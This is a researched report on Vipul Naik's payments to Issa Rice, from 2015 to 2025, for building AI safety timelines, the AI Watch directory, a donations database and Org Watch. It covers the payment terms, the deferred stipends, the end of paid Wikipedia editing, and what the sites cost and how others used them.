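# Vipul Naik's payments to Issa Rice for AI safety timelines and databases

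## How the arrangement began, 2015 to early 2017

Vipul Naik, a private donor and writer, has paid Issa Rice, a programmer and researcher, to compile free online reference works since 2015. Much of the work dealt with philanthropy, global health and Wikipedia, and some dealt with AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Three of the resulting sites are relevant to AI safety. The Timelines Wiki, which Rice hosts, has tables of dated, sourced events in the history of an organization or subject. AI Watch, also Rice's, is a database of people, organizations and positions in AI safety. The Donations List Website, which belongs to Naik and which Rice helped build, lets visitors look up individual grants and donations by donor, recipient or cause.

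Naik studied mathematics and computer science at the Chennai Mathematical Institute in India, according to Longterm Wiki's *Biography* page. He and Rice wrote for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and an early source of money for AI safety. Rice worked for Naik occasionally in 2015 and regularly from early 2016. He also recruited other workers and helped manage them. By mid-2025 Rice had earned just under $80,000 through the arrangement, a small part of it from other clients. Naik posts these sums publicly, task by task, on his contract work portal, the payment ledger.

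### How to read the payment ledger

A task payment covers one piece of work, such as an article or some coding. Each task has its own row with the date, the payer, the sum and the site where the work appeared, and often a link to the exact version of the page Naik was paying for. A stipend covers Rice's working time in a month. Naik paid it on top of the task payments for the same hours, so Rice's wage is the two combined. In February 2017, Rice logged 161 hours and earned a $1,400 stipend and $663 in task payments, or about $13 an hour.

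Rice also earned commissions for guiding other workers. When Naik paid one of them, Rice received a sum equal to 3 to 15 percent of that worker's earnings. Commissions on twelve workers began between June and December 2016, and the largest was $58.60, on $586 of work. Naik also paid Rice royalties of one cent for each view of the Cause Prioritization Wiki, a site about choosing among charitable causes. These came to $166 for roughly 16,600 views between January 2015 and February 2017.

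Alex K. Chen, another of Naik's writers, earned $5,636 in royalties in 2015. Rice's 10 percent commission on them, $564, was more than a quarter of the $2,063 that Rice earned in that first year.

An award credits a sum to Rice's account with Naik, and a transfer is the actual payment, by PayPal or check. Months could pass between the two.

### A price for each article

The oldest task on Rice's page in the payment ledger, from March 2015, is advice about websites for student notes, for which Naik paid $100. In April Rice earned $20 for his first attempt at a Wikipedia article. He was drafting an article on A Plus, a media company, when somebody else published one, so he merged his material into it. Later that year Naik paid $300 for a wikiHow guide to archiving websites and $250 for an Effective Altruism Forum article about the nonprofit program of Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator. The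 most Rice ever earned for a Wikipedia article was $400, at the end of 2015, for the one on Form 1040, the main US income tax return.

By then Naik had already been buying Wikipedia writing from Chen, on different terms. Naik's *Sponsored Wikipedia editing* describes a scheme that began in April 2015 and paid mainly by readership: $1 for every 1,000 views of Chen's older pages and $1 for every 500 views of pages created that year. A page that Naik had requested or approved could also earn a one-time sum, normally $25, if it met his standard. Chen mostly wrote about what interested him, and the pages were often too short or incomplete to earn the $25, so Naik introduced a shorter list of pages with higher prices and deadlines. Chen earned the full $60 for a timeline of Reddit but only $35 of a possible $60 for a timeline of Uber, because Naik cut the price each time he extended the deadline.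 The commissions on Chen's earnings arose because Rice helped to work out the mechanics of this deal.

Naik paid for Rice's own articles by the piece. In early 2016 these were mostly about US tax forms, and Naik paid $100 for the article on Form W-2, $50 for Form W-9, and $25 for Form 1096. The subjects then shifted to global health and philanthropy. Naik paid $190 for a timeline of global health, including a $20 bonus for finishing it, $101 for an article on the "child survival revolution", and $30 to $40 each for many short pages on organizations and people. He also paid $100 for an article on the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism. After writing it, Rice updated Wikipedia's tables of grants by the Open Philanthropy Project and its partner Good Ventures every month. By the end of 2016, Naik was paying $5 for each monthly update plus $5 for each new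 grant, up to a limit of $50. The December update had seven new grants, so he paid $40 for it.

Naik paid Rice $6,253 for tasks in 2016, including $2,823 for work on Wikipedia, more than for any other site. The largest task of the year, at $925, was a study of a decline in Wikipedia's pageviews, though the study itself was not on Wikipedia. Naik also made partial payments for projects that stalled. He had intended to pay $300 for a mid-year review of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, but the work stopped in July 2016. In December 2017 the two settled on $100, which Naik entered as a "severance fee".

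### Stipends that waited on a start-up

Naik added a stipend starting in February 2016 and at first deferred all of it. From May, he awarded a small part at the end of each month and held back the rest.

| Month of work | Awarded at month's end | Deferred | Date of the deferred award |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | none | $700 | December 28, 2016 |
| March 2016 | none | $900 | December 28, 2016 |
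| April 2016 | none | $900 | March 24, 2017 |
| May 2016 | $300 | $1,000 | March 24, 2017 |
| June and July 2016 | $250 each | $1,250 each | March 24, 2017 |
| August 2016 | $190 | $960 | March 24, 2017 |
| September and October 2016 | $250 each | $1,250 each | March 24, 2017 |
| November and December 2016 | $250 each | $750 each | March 24, 2017 |
| January 2017 | $250 | $1,200 | March 24, 2017 |
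| February 2017 | $250 | $1,150 | March 24, 2017 |

The standard stipend from June was therefore $250 paid immediately and $1,250 paid later. Naik said he changed the split "to conserve cash". The immediate part fell by $50, but the full stipend rose from $1,300 to $1,500. The lower figures in other months reflect time Rice took off or spent on personal projects.

Naik awarded the February and March stipends in December as an end-of-year payment. He awarded everything else, $11,710 in all, on a single day in March 2017 and gave the same reason for each sum, the "achievement of LiftIgniter milestone".

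LiftIgniter sold software that used machine learning to choose which content a website or app should show each visitor. Indraneel Mukherjee and Adam Spector founded the company in 2014 (Digital Commerce 360, 2017). Wellfound, a directory of start-ups, lists Naik among the company's people without giving his role. Naik does not explain the milestone in the ledger, but he was probably an employee or a shareholder, and the milestone probably either brought him money or made his income safer. It could have been the company's profitable first quarter of 2017, which fits the date. The company's $6.4 million funding round is less likely, because it was reported in August, five months after Naik had released the stipends.

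The deferral put a good deal of risk on Rice. By the end of February 2017 he had $11,710 outstanding, against about $13,990 in awards of every kind over the previous two years. If the milestone was a real condition, most of his pay for regular work hung on the fortunes of a young company over which he had no control. It may have been a softer condition than that. Naik had paid the February and March stipends without waiting for any milestone, and he might have found the rest some other way. Still, Rice was in effect lending to his employer with no fixed date of repayment, and no interest on the deferred stipends appears in the ledger. (Naik did once pay him for waiting. In April 2018, when the two had let a balance build up to $18,000 to save on the trouble of transfers, Rice received $6 for "payout patience".)

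Task payments limited the loss, because Naik did not tie them to LiftIgniter. Without the deferred part of the stipend, Rice would have earned $966.50 for February 2017 instead of $2,116.50.

The day after the March award, Naik sent Rice a check for $12,000, which Rice received on April 17. A second check, for $15,000, finished paying off the deferred stipends, but Rice did not receive it until October 12, 2017. Some of his pay for 2016 therefore took at least nine months to reach him.

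### Why the paid editing stopped

While the stipends were pending, the Wikipedia work ran into trouble. Wikipedia's editors had already deleted an article on the technology company Triplebyte, which had earned Rice $31, after a deletion discussion. In February 2017, Rice tried to add a table he had compiled of grants by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a job worth $220, to Wikipedia's article on the foundation. Another editor reverted the change. Rice kept a copy in his user space, the area of Wikipedia attached to his own account, where search engines could still find it.

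Rice kept working for a few more weeks. On March 1 he earned $100 for expanding a timeline of GitHub to more than five times its former size. The last payment for Wikipedia work in the ledger, dated March 3, was $29 for updates to the timeline of Reddit. Naik left the usual $10 base payment out of that amount because Rice had not finished the expansion before the "shutdown of contract work". By then, Rice had earned $4,146 for work on Wikipedia over two years.

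Naik writes that the experiment "came to an abrupt end after it created controversy in the Wikipedia community". He points to two discussions, one on the conflict-of-interest noticeboard and the other on the noticeboard where editors report incidents to administrators. He does not describe or dispute the editors' objections in his account, but the choice of the first noticeboard indicates that conflict of interest was part of the complaint.

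Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, as it stood in 2024, required paid editors to disclose who was paying them, on whose behalf they were editing, and any other relevant affiliation. Naik was the employer in this sense, even though he was spending his own money and had nothing to sell. He chose many of the subjects, and a good number were organizations he followed as a donor. The work could also come close to writing on a charity's behalf. In July 2016, Rice earned $10 for changes to the article on the Against Malaria Foundation, based on corrections that its founder, Rob Mather, had emailed.

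Naik was open about the payments. He advertised for writers on the Effective Altruism Forum in April and December 2016, and he published lists of articles with their prices. This counts against the idea that he was trying to hide the money, but it does not show whether each editor made the disclosures that Wikipedia required. A price list on Naik's own site would not by itself have met a disclosure rule. He also held back the one-time payment to Chen when a page fell short of his standard. Naik adds that much of the sponsored content stayed on Wikipedia after the payments ended.

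In November 2017 Naik paid Rice $700 of a budgeted $1,000 for a fuller retrospective on their experience with paid editing. He described it in the ledger as "still unpublished" and made no further payment for it through June 2025. Rice had also earned $300 in March 2017 for research into how different kinds of people edit Wikipedia and for software that charts an editor's history on the site.

On March 20, 2017, less than three weeks after the last paid Wikipedia edit, Naik awarded Rice $200 for migrating timelines from Wikipedia to the new Timelines Wiki. Rice ran the new site himself, so the editor who had reverted his table on Wikipedia had no say there, but Rice also lost Wikipedia's readers and outside checking. The Arnold Foundation data went to another site, the Donations List Website. Rice had designed that site's first database tables in January, for $155, and on March 22 he earned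 $60 for preparing the foundation's grants to go into them.

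## Building the three sites, 2017 to mid-2018

### What full-time work paid

After clearing the deferred stipends in March 2017, Naik stopped deferring. From that month until April 2018, he awarded Rice the full $1,500 stipend every month except May 2017, when the stipend was $1,304. He also paid Rice for tasks, in amounts that varied much more, from $120 in May 2017 to $1,787 in December 2017.

December 2017 was the best-paid month of the arrangement, counting each deferred stipend in the month Rice worked for it. He logged 176 hours and earned $3,287, or about $18.70 an hour. A little over $10 of that hourly rate came from tasks and about $8.50 from the stipend.

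The December figure somewhat overstates Rice's earnings for that month's work, because part of the work was done earlier. A $475 payment for cleaning up economic data covered work since the end of October, and another $212 was for daily backups of Wikipedia content over the previous 53 weeks. Over the 14 months from March 2017 to April 2018, Rice averaged about $2,350 a month, which includes a total of $945 from two other clients.

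Just under half of the task money in those months, $5,699 of $12,124, went to the Timelines Wiki, AI Watch and the Donations List Website. AI Watch accounted for only $150. Rice spent much of the remaining time on a database of economic development, notes on people who interested him and Naik, and research into how to choose among charitable causes.

Naik paid Rice about $8.50 an hour for coding on the Donations List Website, about $6.25 for AI Watch, and $5 for most of the self-directed research on charitable causes. For 113 hours of reading about development economics, Rice got a $300 supplement to his stipend, or $2.65 an hour. Naik does not explain the differences. He may have paid more for work whose results he could check, or more for his own site than for Rice's. Rice's stipend covered the reading as well as the coding, which reduced the effect of the different rates.

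The full-time terms ended after April 2018. In May the stipend was $540.

### Timelines priced by the page

The main part of a Timelines Wiki page is the full timeline, a table with one row per event. Many pages also have a "big picture", or overview, and some list what the timeline is still missing. Rice could add other tables where they suited the subject. His page on the Against Malaria Foundation, for which Naik paid $155 in April 2017, had 128 references, a big picture and a table of how estimates of the charity's cost per life saved had changed. Two weeks later Rice earned $120 for a less complete page on the Gates Foundation, which had 78 references, covered events only from 2011 on and had no big picture.

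Naik paid Rice for the finished page, and the stipend covered the background reading. Naik said the $125 price for a timeline of electricity adoption did not cover all the research behind it, and that Rice could expect to earn more by expanding the page with the rest of what he had learned.

Naik and Rice do not seem to have set a fixed price per row. In August 2016 Naik had paid Rice $40 for code that estimated a timeline's value from its attributes, but they had tried it on only a few pages. Naik's payments in 2017 and 2018 mostly come to between $1.50 and $3 a row. For a later timeline of private foundations, they agreed in advance on $90 for 60 rows.

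These are the AI safety timelines that Rice completed in this period:

| Subject | Paid | Price | Rows | Length of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit | July 2017 | $250 | not recorded | 74 kB |
| AI safety as a whole | October 2017 | $170 | 83 | 41 kB |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research groups | February 2018 | $50 | 19 | 11 kB |
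| Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford | March 2018 | $300 | 150 | 92 kB |
| OpenAI, an AI developer | May 2018 | $100 | 37 | 29 kB |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at Berkeley | May 2018 | $30 | 11 | 7 kB |

Longer timelines cost less per row. The timelines of AI safety and the Future of Humanity Institute cost about $2 per row, while the three shortest cost about $2.70. Some of the work, such as setting up the page and finding the main sources, probably took about the same time regardless of length.

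The timeline of AI safety covered the whole field in 83 rows, just over half as many as the timeline of the Future of Humanity Institute. It averaged roughly 500 bytes per row, including the formatting and the rest of the page, which left room for a sentence or two and a citation for each event. A reader who wanted more on one organization would have needed that organization's own timeline.

Another client, Alex Flint, not Naik, paid the $300 for the longest page, which covered the Future of Humanity Institute. OpenAI's page had only 37 rows, but OpenAI dated from the end of 2015 and the institute from 2005. Rice recorded slightly more events per year for OpenAI, so the length of the institute's page does not show that Flint's money bought unusual depth.

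Rice earned $250 for building a version of the MIRI page, which Naik expanded without counting his own additions toward the price. In February 2018, Rice earned $25 for another 6.6 kB of updates. They also shared the page on Facebook and on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people interested in AI safety write. Rice and Naik also worked together on a timeline of economic statistics, each writing about half of the version for which Rice received $145.

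AI safety was not the wiki's main subject in its first year. In August 2017 alone, Naik paid $475 for four timelines about libertarianism and think tanks in the United States, more than the $420 he paid that year for the timelines of MIRI and AI safety combined. He also bought a 118-row timeline of Bitcoin for $180. The emphasis changed in 2018. Four of the six new timelines that Rice completed between January and June are in the table above. The other two covered Google Brain, an AI research team at Google ($75), and the rationality community ($70), which grew up around LessWrong and overlaps heavily with AI safety.

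Naik and Rice also had to run the wiki and find readers for it. In March 2018 Naik paid $320, of which $240 was for a year of hosting and maintenance and $80 was for additional work, including a script to fill in the table on the wiki's main page. Naik used numbers from that table to calculate his payments to Sebastian Sanchez, another timeline writer. A month later Rice earned $119 for 19 hours of thinking about how to improve the wiki and attract more people to it. One result was a Reddit forum, where he posted regularly.

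### AI Watch and its rules for inclusion

Rice designed AI Watch to record who works where, which is hard to look up in a timeline. Someone who interns at one organization and later takes a research job at another may not appear in either timeline. In AI Watch's *About*, he dates the start of development to October 23, 2017, a week before he finished the timeline of AI safety. He built the site partly because he knew of no single place to find new people in the field.

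Rice first gave the database three tables, for people, organizations and positions, and later added products, meaning tools and websites. Each row in the positions table links a person to an organization and gives the job title, along with the start date, end date and type of employment where Rice could find them. A person who has held four jobs can therefore have four rows, and a visitor can see an organization's past and present staff.

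Rice's rules for including people are loose, and he calls them "best guesses". He generally looks for public work on AI safety that is new or that summarizes the subject in an original way. Besides academic papers, he may count blog posts, flowcharts, Facebook posts and substantial comments on other people's posts, but not repetitions of standard arguments or journalists' reports of papers. He also notices whose names keep coming up in discussions and on lists of workshop participants.

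Staff of AI safety organizations can be listed without any such work. Rice adds office managers, for example, but would leave out someone who did the same job elsewhere. He was unsure about this rule. He also worried that requiring only a couple of blog posts might let in more people than he could keep up with, though at the time he did not think this had happened. He expected tags to help visitors pick out the more active people.

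For an organization, Rice looks for an explicit statement of interest in AI safety, preferably with some work to back it up. An organization also qualifies if someone with an explicit interest in AI safety argues that its work is relevant. Organizations that work only partly on safety are harder to handle, such as a company building advanced AI or an institute that studies several kinds of global catastrophe. For these, he tries to add only the people who work on AI safety. If he cannot tell who they are, he adds everyone.

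This makes it risky to compare organizations by their number of entries. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees, 10 of whom work on safety. If the first says which employees work on safety and the second does not, Rice's rule would give the first 10 entries and the second 100. The second would look far more committed to safety because it disclosed less about its staff.

Rice adds products to AI Watch if he remembers seeing them and they are reasonably usable, useful and polished. The site lists researchers' employers but not funders, because Rice hoped that the Donations List Website would cover funders and that he could eventually connect the two sites.

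Rice admitted that he had done little planning. He feared that the site might track the wrong thing, or that the field itself might go in the wrong direction and the site would follow. Meanwhile he was "pretty mindlessly just adding things". That is a reasonable way to start a directory, since the problems with a rule for what to include often become clear only after a few hundred cases. But it makes the number of people on AI Watch a poor measure of the size of the field.

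By November 7, 2017, two weeks after starting, Rice had entered 309 people. Naik paid him $150 for this first phase, which took 23 hours and 51 minutes and also included designing the database and writing the code to display it. Even if Rice had spent all of that time on data entry, he would have averaged less than five minutes per person, which is enough to copy a name and a job from a team page but hardly enough to reconstruct a career.

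The $150 excludes Rice's stipend. Rice writes on AI Watch that the site's full cost should include a share of his stipend proportional to the hours he spent on it, and he promises to add the calculation. Based on the December figures, the stipend for the first phase was roughly $200, at about $8.50 an hour. That brings the total to about $350, or a little over a dollar per person.

In May 2018 Rice spent two full days (16 hours) adding data on MIRI's people and building tools to summarize that data, for $100. That was two-thirds of the time he had spent on the whole database in its first phase. The following month he extended the same code and data to organizations outside AI safety, under the name Org Watch. He described its criteria for inclusion as "completely arbitrary" (Org Watch's *About*).

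Rice released all the code and data into the public domain, so anyone can reuse them. Contributors to AI Watch type new rows into a text file, rather than into a form on the website, using the format that the database software requires. Often the file holds the positions at a single organization. Contributors can find the information on LinkedIn, in blog posts, or on old team pages archived in the Wayback Machine. They then reload the database to check for errors and upload the file to the code-sharing site GitHub.

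Reloading the database catches only mistakes in format, so Rice also provides searches for mistakes in content. One finds people at the same organization who share a last name, which may mean that somebody has entered the same person twice, for example as Alex and as Alexander. Another finds people with two current jobs at one organization, which usually means that the first job has ended and nobody has added the end date.

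The database has grown a good deal since 2017. By January 2022, Rice was limiting the home pages of AI Watch and Org Watch to the top 300 entries, plus ties. According to *AI Watch and Org Watch*, a listing in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, the repository with the code and data for both sites took up 3.08 MB in January 2026, which is large for a collection made mostly of short rows of text.

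### Importing grants into the Donations List Website

The Donations List Website covers the funders that Rice left out of AI Watch. Each record describes a single donation and lists the donor, the recipient (or "donee"), and the amount, with a column for notes.

Information about MIRI itself goes in a separate record, so that nobody has to retype it for every grant. This record has fields for the organization's cause area, former name, country, launch date, key people, website, social media accounts and Timelines Wiki page. Rice's working notes for AI Watch include a command that pulls these details from the donations database for every recipient whose cause area includes "AI risk". He could use it to fill in organizations on AI Watch without looking them up again, a first step toward connecting the sites.

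Rice had updated Wikipedia's tables of grants by hand, but for the Donations List Website he wrote scripts. A script reads a foundation's published list of grants and turns each grant into a row that the database can load. Writing a script takes longer than entering a few grants by hand, but it can process thousands, and Rice can adapt it when the foundation publishes more.

The prices of the first two large imports depended on how much work Rice had already done. Naik paid only $60 for the Arnold Foundation's grants because Rice had already compiled them for Wikipedia. In April 2017 Rice earned $230 for the Gates Foundation's grants, which he took from the registry of the International Aid Transparency Initiative, where donors publish their spending in a common format. He had some experience with this data from using it for Wikipedia tables in 2016.

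When lists from many donors are combined, the same recipient can appear under several names, because donors may write the name differently and some recipients change their names. MIRI was the Singularity Institute until 2013, so a visitor who searched for one name could miss grants made under the other. In July 2017 Naik paid Rice $300 for about five and a half days of work that included merging duplicate recipients and measuring how similar donors were.

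Peter Hurford, the other outside client of this period, paid Rice $75 in August to add the Open Philanthropy Project's relationship disclosures to the site. The Project published these with its grants to describe ties between its staff and the people it funded. The site then showed how much money had gone to grants with a disclosure in each year. In September Rice added grants from the Effective Altruism Grants program and donations that individuals had reported in a survey of the effective altruism community. These sources brought in private donors and small projects that large foundations' lists would not have included.

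In January 2018, Rice spent 79 hours and 20 minutes on problems with importing grants from various donors. Naik paid him $675 for it, the largest task payment for any of the three sites. Adding a share of the stipend at December's rate would roughly double the cost, to about $1,350. From December 2017 to June 2018, Rice spent 204 hours on this kind of work and earned $1,738 in task payments.

Donors publish their grants in many different formats, so each new donor could require new code. A script also isn't much use until it can handle a foundation's whole list. Getting AI Watch started had taken less than 24 hours because Rice could enter one person at a time and fill in missing details later.

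## Upkeep, other contractors and total cost, mid-2018 to 2026

Naik kept paying a stipend after the full-time terms ended in April 2018, but he scaled it to the hours Rice worked, and Rice worked fewer and fewer. After a rise to $791 in July, the stipend fell to $231 by December. From 2019 on it never reached $300 in any month. These are Rice's earnings after the change, from Vipul Naik's contract work portal:

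| Period | Task payments | Stipend | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2018 | $4,327 | $4,397 | not estimated |
| 2019 | $3,163 | $1,792 | not estimated |
| 2020 | $1,539 | $1,233 | 137 |
| 2021 | $903 | $449 | 50 |
| 2022 | $896 | $428 | 48 |
| 2023 | $772 | $432 | 39 |
| 2024 | $324 | $73 | 7 |
| January to June 2025 | $232 | $279 | 25 |

Each figure for hours is the stipend divided by an hourly rate of $9 from December 2019 and $11 from January 2023. The stipends fit these rates closely, since every one from December 2019 to December 2022 is an exact multiple of nine cents, the pay for a hundredth of an hour at $9, and nearly every later one is a multiple of eleven cents.

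In October 2024 Rice received a stipend of $1.10 for six minutes of work and no task payments. In November he earned nothing. From January 2020 to June 2025 he worked about 306 hours for Naik, fewer than he worked in February and December 2017 combined.

The whole decline came from Rice working less, since his hourly pay went up. In 2022 Naik paid $9.50 an hour for most tasks, or $18.50 with the stipend, about the same as in December 2017, Rice's best month. From January 2023 the combined rate was $22.50.

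Naik also began to set limits on the hours for small jobs, often a maximum and sometimes a minimum. In April 2023, Rice used the newer ChatGPT 4 to rerun the prompts from one of Naik's LessWrong posts about ChatGPT. The work took 29 minutes, and Naik paid him $11.50 for the agreed minimum of one hour.

The transfers also shrank. Naik sent his last check, for $10,000, in December 2018 and used PayPal after that. The balance he owed Rice grew to $4,763 by July 2019 before he paid it off, and later he usually settled two or three times a year. At the end of June 2025 he owed $66.58.

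### What Naik still paid for

Work on the Timelines Wiki, AI Watch and the Donations List Website accounted for 38 percent of Rice's task payments in 2017. From 2022 to 2024, work on those sites and Org Watch accounted for 91 percent. Naik had mostly stopped buying research and articles from Rice by then, but the sites still needed someone to run them.

The Timelines Wiki cost the most. From July 2018 to the end of 2024, Rice earned about $2,440 for hosting it and working on its code, and only $278 for new timelines. For 2022, Naik paid $240 for hosting and $60 for updating the table on the main page. For 2023, he paid $220 for hosting and $200 for updating the table and moving the site to a new version of Google Analytics. He described the $220 as an increase from $180, which does not match his entry for 2022. For 2024, he paid $225 for hosting and $50 for the table, which Rice had updated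 only five times. Rice also earned small sums for making the daily backups more efficient and finding out why one had failed.

The hosting fee paid Rice for his effort. Naik covered the server bills separately, and they do not seem to be in the ledger, where Rice's total reimbursements have remained at $401.03 since December 2016.

After a $50 page in July 2018, Naik did not pay Rice for another new timeline until 2022, when they settled payment for two that Rice had left unfinished. Rice had started a timeline of effective altruism in 2019 and then lost interest. He had written 75 rows in 20 hours, out of an agreed limit of 32 hours. Naik paid him $60 plus $7.50 an hour, or $210 in total. Rice had also dropped the timeline of private foundations after 15 of the planned 60 rows. Naik paid him $18 for it, or $1.20 a row instead of the original $1.50.

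The timeline of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got even less attention. In June 2022 Rice earned $2.41 for spending 33 minutes correcting events in the institute's history after receiving new information. Naik used a lower task rate for this work, about $4.38 an hour, and applied the same rate to a separate AI safety wiki. Rice had earned $34 for work on that wiki in 2020.

Rice's paid work on the Donations List Website declined faster. He earned $422 for it in 2019 and $36 in 2022, when he answered a visitor's question and reviewed scripts that check for new grants by foundations. He then earned nothing for it for almost three years. The site may still have changed in that time, because Naik owns it and could add grants himself without any payment to record.

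In May 2025 Rice returned to fix a cross-site scripting vulnerability. If a website prints outside text without checking it, an attacker can insert code that runs in other visitors' browsers. Rice changed the site's print statements so that browsers would treat such text as plain text. He finished in 57 minutes and earned $10.92.

That was the only task payment for the Donations List Website in the first half of 2025. Rice earned $232 for tasks in those six months, and $211 of that was for scripts and data entry to process Naik's own records, work unrelated to the reference sites.

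### Org Watch

Org Watch went online on June 21, 2018. Rice earned $396 for it that month, more than Naik had paid for AI Watch up to then. By June 2025 the total for Org Watch was $1,795, over three and a half times the total for AI Watch. Rice wrote all the code for both sites. On the *About* page for the extension of AI Watch, he credits Sebastian Sanchez, Amana Rice and Naik with contributing to the data.

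From 2022, most of Rice's paid time on Org Watch went to advising other people. He, Naik and Sanchez met several times between June and August 2022 to work out how to improve the existing data, how to collect better data in future and which organizations to do first. Rice logged about seven hours in these meetings. In May he had been in touch with a potential funder for the site, but no new Org Watch funder appears among his later payers.

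The payments then became tiny. In 2024 Naik made eleven payments for Org Watch, totaling $48.90 for four and a quarter hours of work, much of it helping Sanchez. One payment in June 2025 was 24 cents for one minute. Recording a payment that small must take time worth more than the payment itself, but it makes the ledger unusually complete.

AI Watch and Org Watch share a database, so it is hard to separate their costs. In December 2022 Rice updated the data on the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, and Naik entered the payment under Org Watch, so some of the Org Watch money went toward keeping AI safety data up to date. In June 2023 Rice spent 16 minutes, with Naik's help, excluding people and organizations outside AI from AI Watch, and this work was entered under AI Watch.

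Somebody was still working on the two sites in 2026. Ecosyste.ms lists the last change to the AI Watch repository as January 30 of that year, when 138 issues were open. Some of these may not be faults, because contributors also use issues to track data entry and label them as ready for review when they finish. Even so, 138 is a lot for a project to which Rice was giving a few hours a year.

### Sebastian Sanchez and the Future Fund timelines

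Rice writes in *Portfolio of Issa Rice* that he produced only a small fraction of the Timelines Wiki's timelines and that he thinks Sanchez wrote most of them. Naik also paid Sanchez, whose payments are listed on a separate page of the ledger, so the payments for Rice's timelines are a minor part of what the wiki cost to write.

Sanchez worked from a to-do list on the Timelines Wiki, which has places for timelines he wants to propose and for ones somebody has requested or accepted. A timeline can also come back with feedback, such as a note asking for rows on the Y Combinator batches that included its most successful companies. An entry comes off the list once the timeline is on Sanchez's page in the ledger. Rice's timelines went through a similar process with Naik, but by 2022 Rice was giving advice on Sanchez's.

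Some of that advice was about AI safety. In July 2022 Rice spent 47 minutes on a 21-point outline for a "timeline of AI timelines", a history of predictions about when advanced AI will arrive, and left it for Sanchez to expand. In September he spent 55 minutes reviewing a timeline of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and left notes on Sanchez's user page. There was also a tentative plan for Sanchez to take over the timeline of effective altruism.

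Sanchez also had outside work at the time, from the Future Fund's Regranting Program, which let people outside the fund's staff choose grants. The Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Naik, Rice and Sanchez discussed Sanchez's timelines for the program at meetings in August, September and October 2022. Rice logged 6 hours and 35 minutes at these meetings, including time on other timelines, and Naik paid him $62.52. The Future Fund is not among Rice's payers, so any grant probably went to Sanchez or Naik.

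The last of these meetings was on October 22, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. In his notes on Rice's work, Naik doesn't give the size of a grant or explain what happened to the money, and he never mentions the program again. Sanchez may have finished the timelines without the program's money, since Naik was used to paying for them himself. Rice had no more paid meetings about the wiki until May 2023, when he, Naik and Sanchez spent 27 minutes on it in a meeting that was mostly about Org Watch.

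### Other people who paid Rice

Naik's ledger also includes $1,788.85 that Rice earned from five other clients:

| Client | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Hurford | 2017 | $645.00 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2019 | $593.85 |
| Alex Flint | 2018 | $300.00 |
| Andy Matuschak | 2021 | $200.00 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2019 | $50.00 |

One of Rice's timelines covered the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which hired him the following year. Its payments match two sums for research notes in July and August 2019. Matuschak apparently paid for a set of questions and answers for Orbit, his software for remembering what one reads. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, seems to have paid for a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, which it runs. Apart from Flint's timeline and some of Hurford's work, none of this money went into the three sites, which depended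 almost entirely on Naik.

### What the sites cost

By the end of June 2025, Rice had earned $79,995.78, including $76,937.98 in task payments and stipends from Naik. The rest came from other clients, commissions ($1,097) and royalties ($172). About 82 percent of the total was for work in 2016, 2017 and 2018, counting each deferred stipend in the year Rice earned it. From January 2020 to June 2025 he earned $7,583, less than he earned in the last three months of 2017.

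The total has probably grown a little since then, because Naik normally pays for the Timelines Wiki's hosting in December. *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik*, a page on his contract work site, shows no payments in its 2026 column, but it covers only one kind of work and would not include payments for the reference sites.

Naik's ledger divides task payments by site, but not the stipend. Naik paid Rice more in stipends ($45,787) than for tasks ($31,151), so the task totals leave out more than half of what he spent on Rice's time.

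Rice earned $500.45 in task payments for AI Watch, but including his stipend brings its cost to around $1,075. The first phase and the two days of work on MIRI in May 2018 took just under 40 hours and earned him $250. He earned the other $250 between 2019 and 2023, mostly in 2019 and 2021, which at $9.50 an hour is about 26 more hours. His stipend for these 66 hours comes to about $575, at roughly $8.50 an hour for the first 40 hours and $9 for the rest. Rice promised on the site to add this calculation but has not done so.

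The other sites need a cruder method, since many of their tasks have no recorded hours. One can assume that each site's share of the stipend in a given year was the same as its share of that year's task payments:

| Site | Task payments | Estimated stipend | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines Wiki | $5,848.75 | $6,500 | $12,300 |
| Donations List Website | $4,332.75 | $6,100 | $10,400 |
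| Org Watch | $1,795.04 | $1,500 | $3,300 |
| AI Watch | $500.45 | $500 | $1,000 |
| All four | $12,476.99 | $14,600 | $27,000 |

For AI Watch, this method gives nearly the same estimate as counting hours. For the Timelines Wiki, the estimate is probably too high, because the yearly hosting fee was worth several hundred dollars and may have involved little work. Rice also spent many hours on research at low task rates, which would have taken up more of the stipend than the method assumes. The true figure for Rice's work on the four sites might be closer to $20,000 or $25,000.

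The sites cost more than these estimates, which leave out pay for Sanchez and the other contractors, server bills, and Naik's unpaid time. Rice wrote only a small part of the Timelines Wiki's content, so the costs left out for that site could easily exceed the $12,300 in the table.

Rice earned about $1,540 for tasks specifically on AI safety, less than 5 percent of his task payments from all clients. About $1,010 of this was for timelines of the field, its organizations and AI developers, including updates and the outline for Sanchez. The rest was for AI Watch and the AI safety wiki. The total excludes the AI safety grants in the Donations List Website and the AI safety organizations that Naik paid for under Org Watch, which he did not price separately.

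## Who has used the sites, and how reliable they are

### Counting the people who work on AI risk

The clearest outside use of any of the three sites was by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In 2022, it estimated that about 300 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. A footnote in its guide to the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, gives AI Watch as the source. Benjamin Hilton went through the organizations on the site and judged what proportion of each one's listed employees did this kind of work. The estimate was rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about 100 to 1,500.

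In December 2022 he raised the estimate to 400. As Hilton (2023) explains in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI*, it combined three counts of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time workers count as one. For the first, he went back to AI Watch and looked at the staff and researchers listed at each organization, both in total and in 2022. The second adapted a count by Gavin Leech that included relevant research at universities. The third adapted Stephen McAleese's count in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022).

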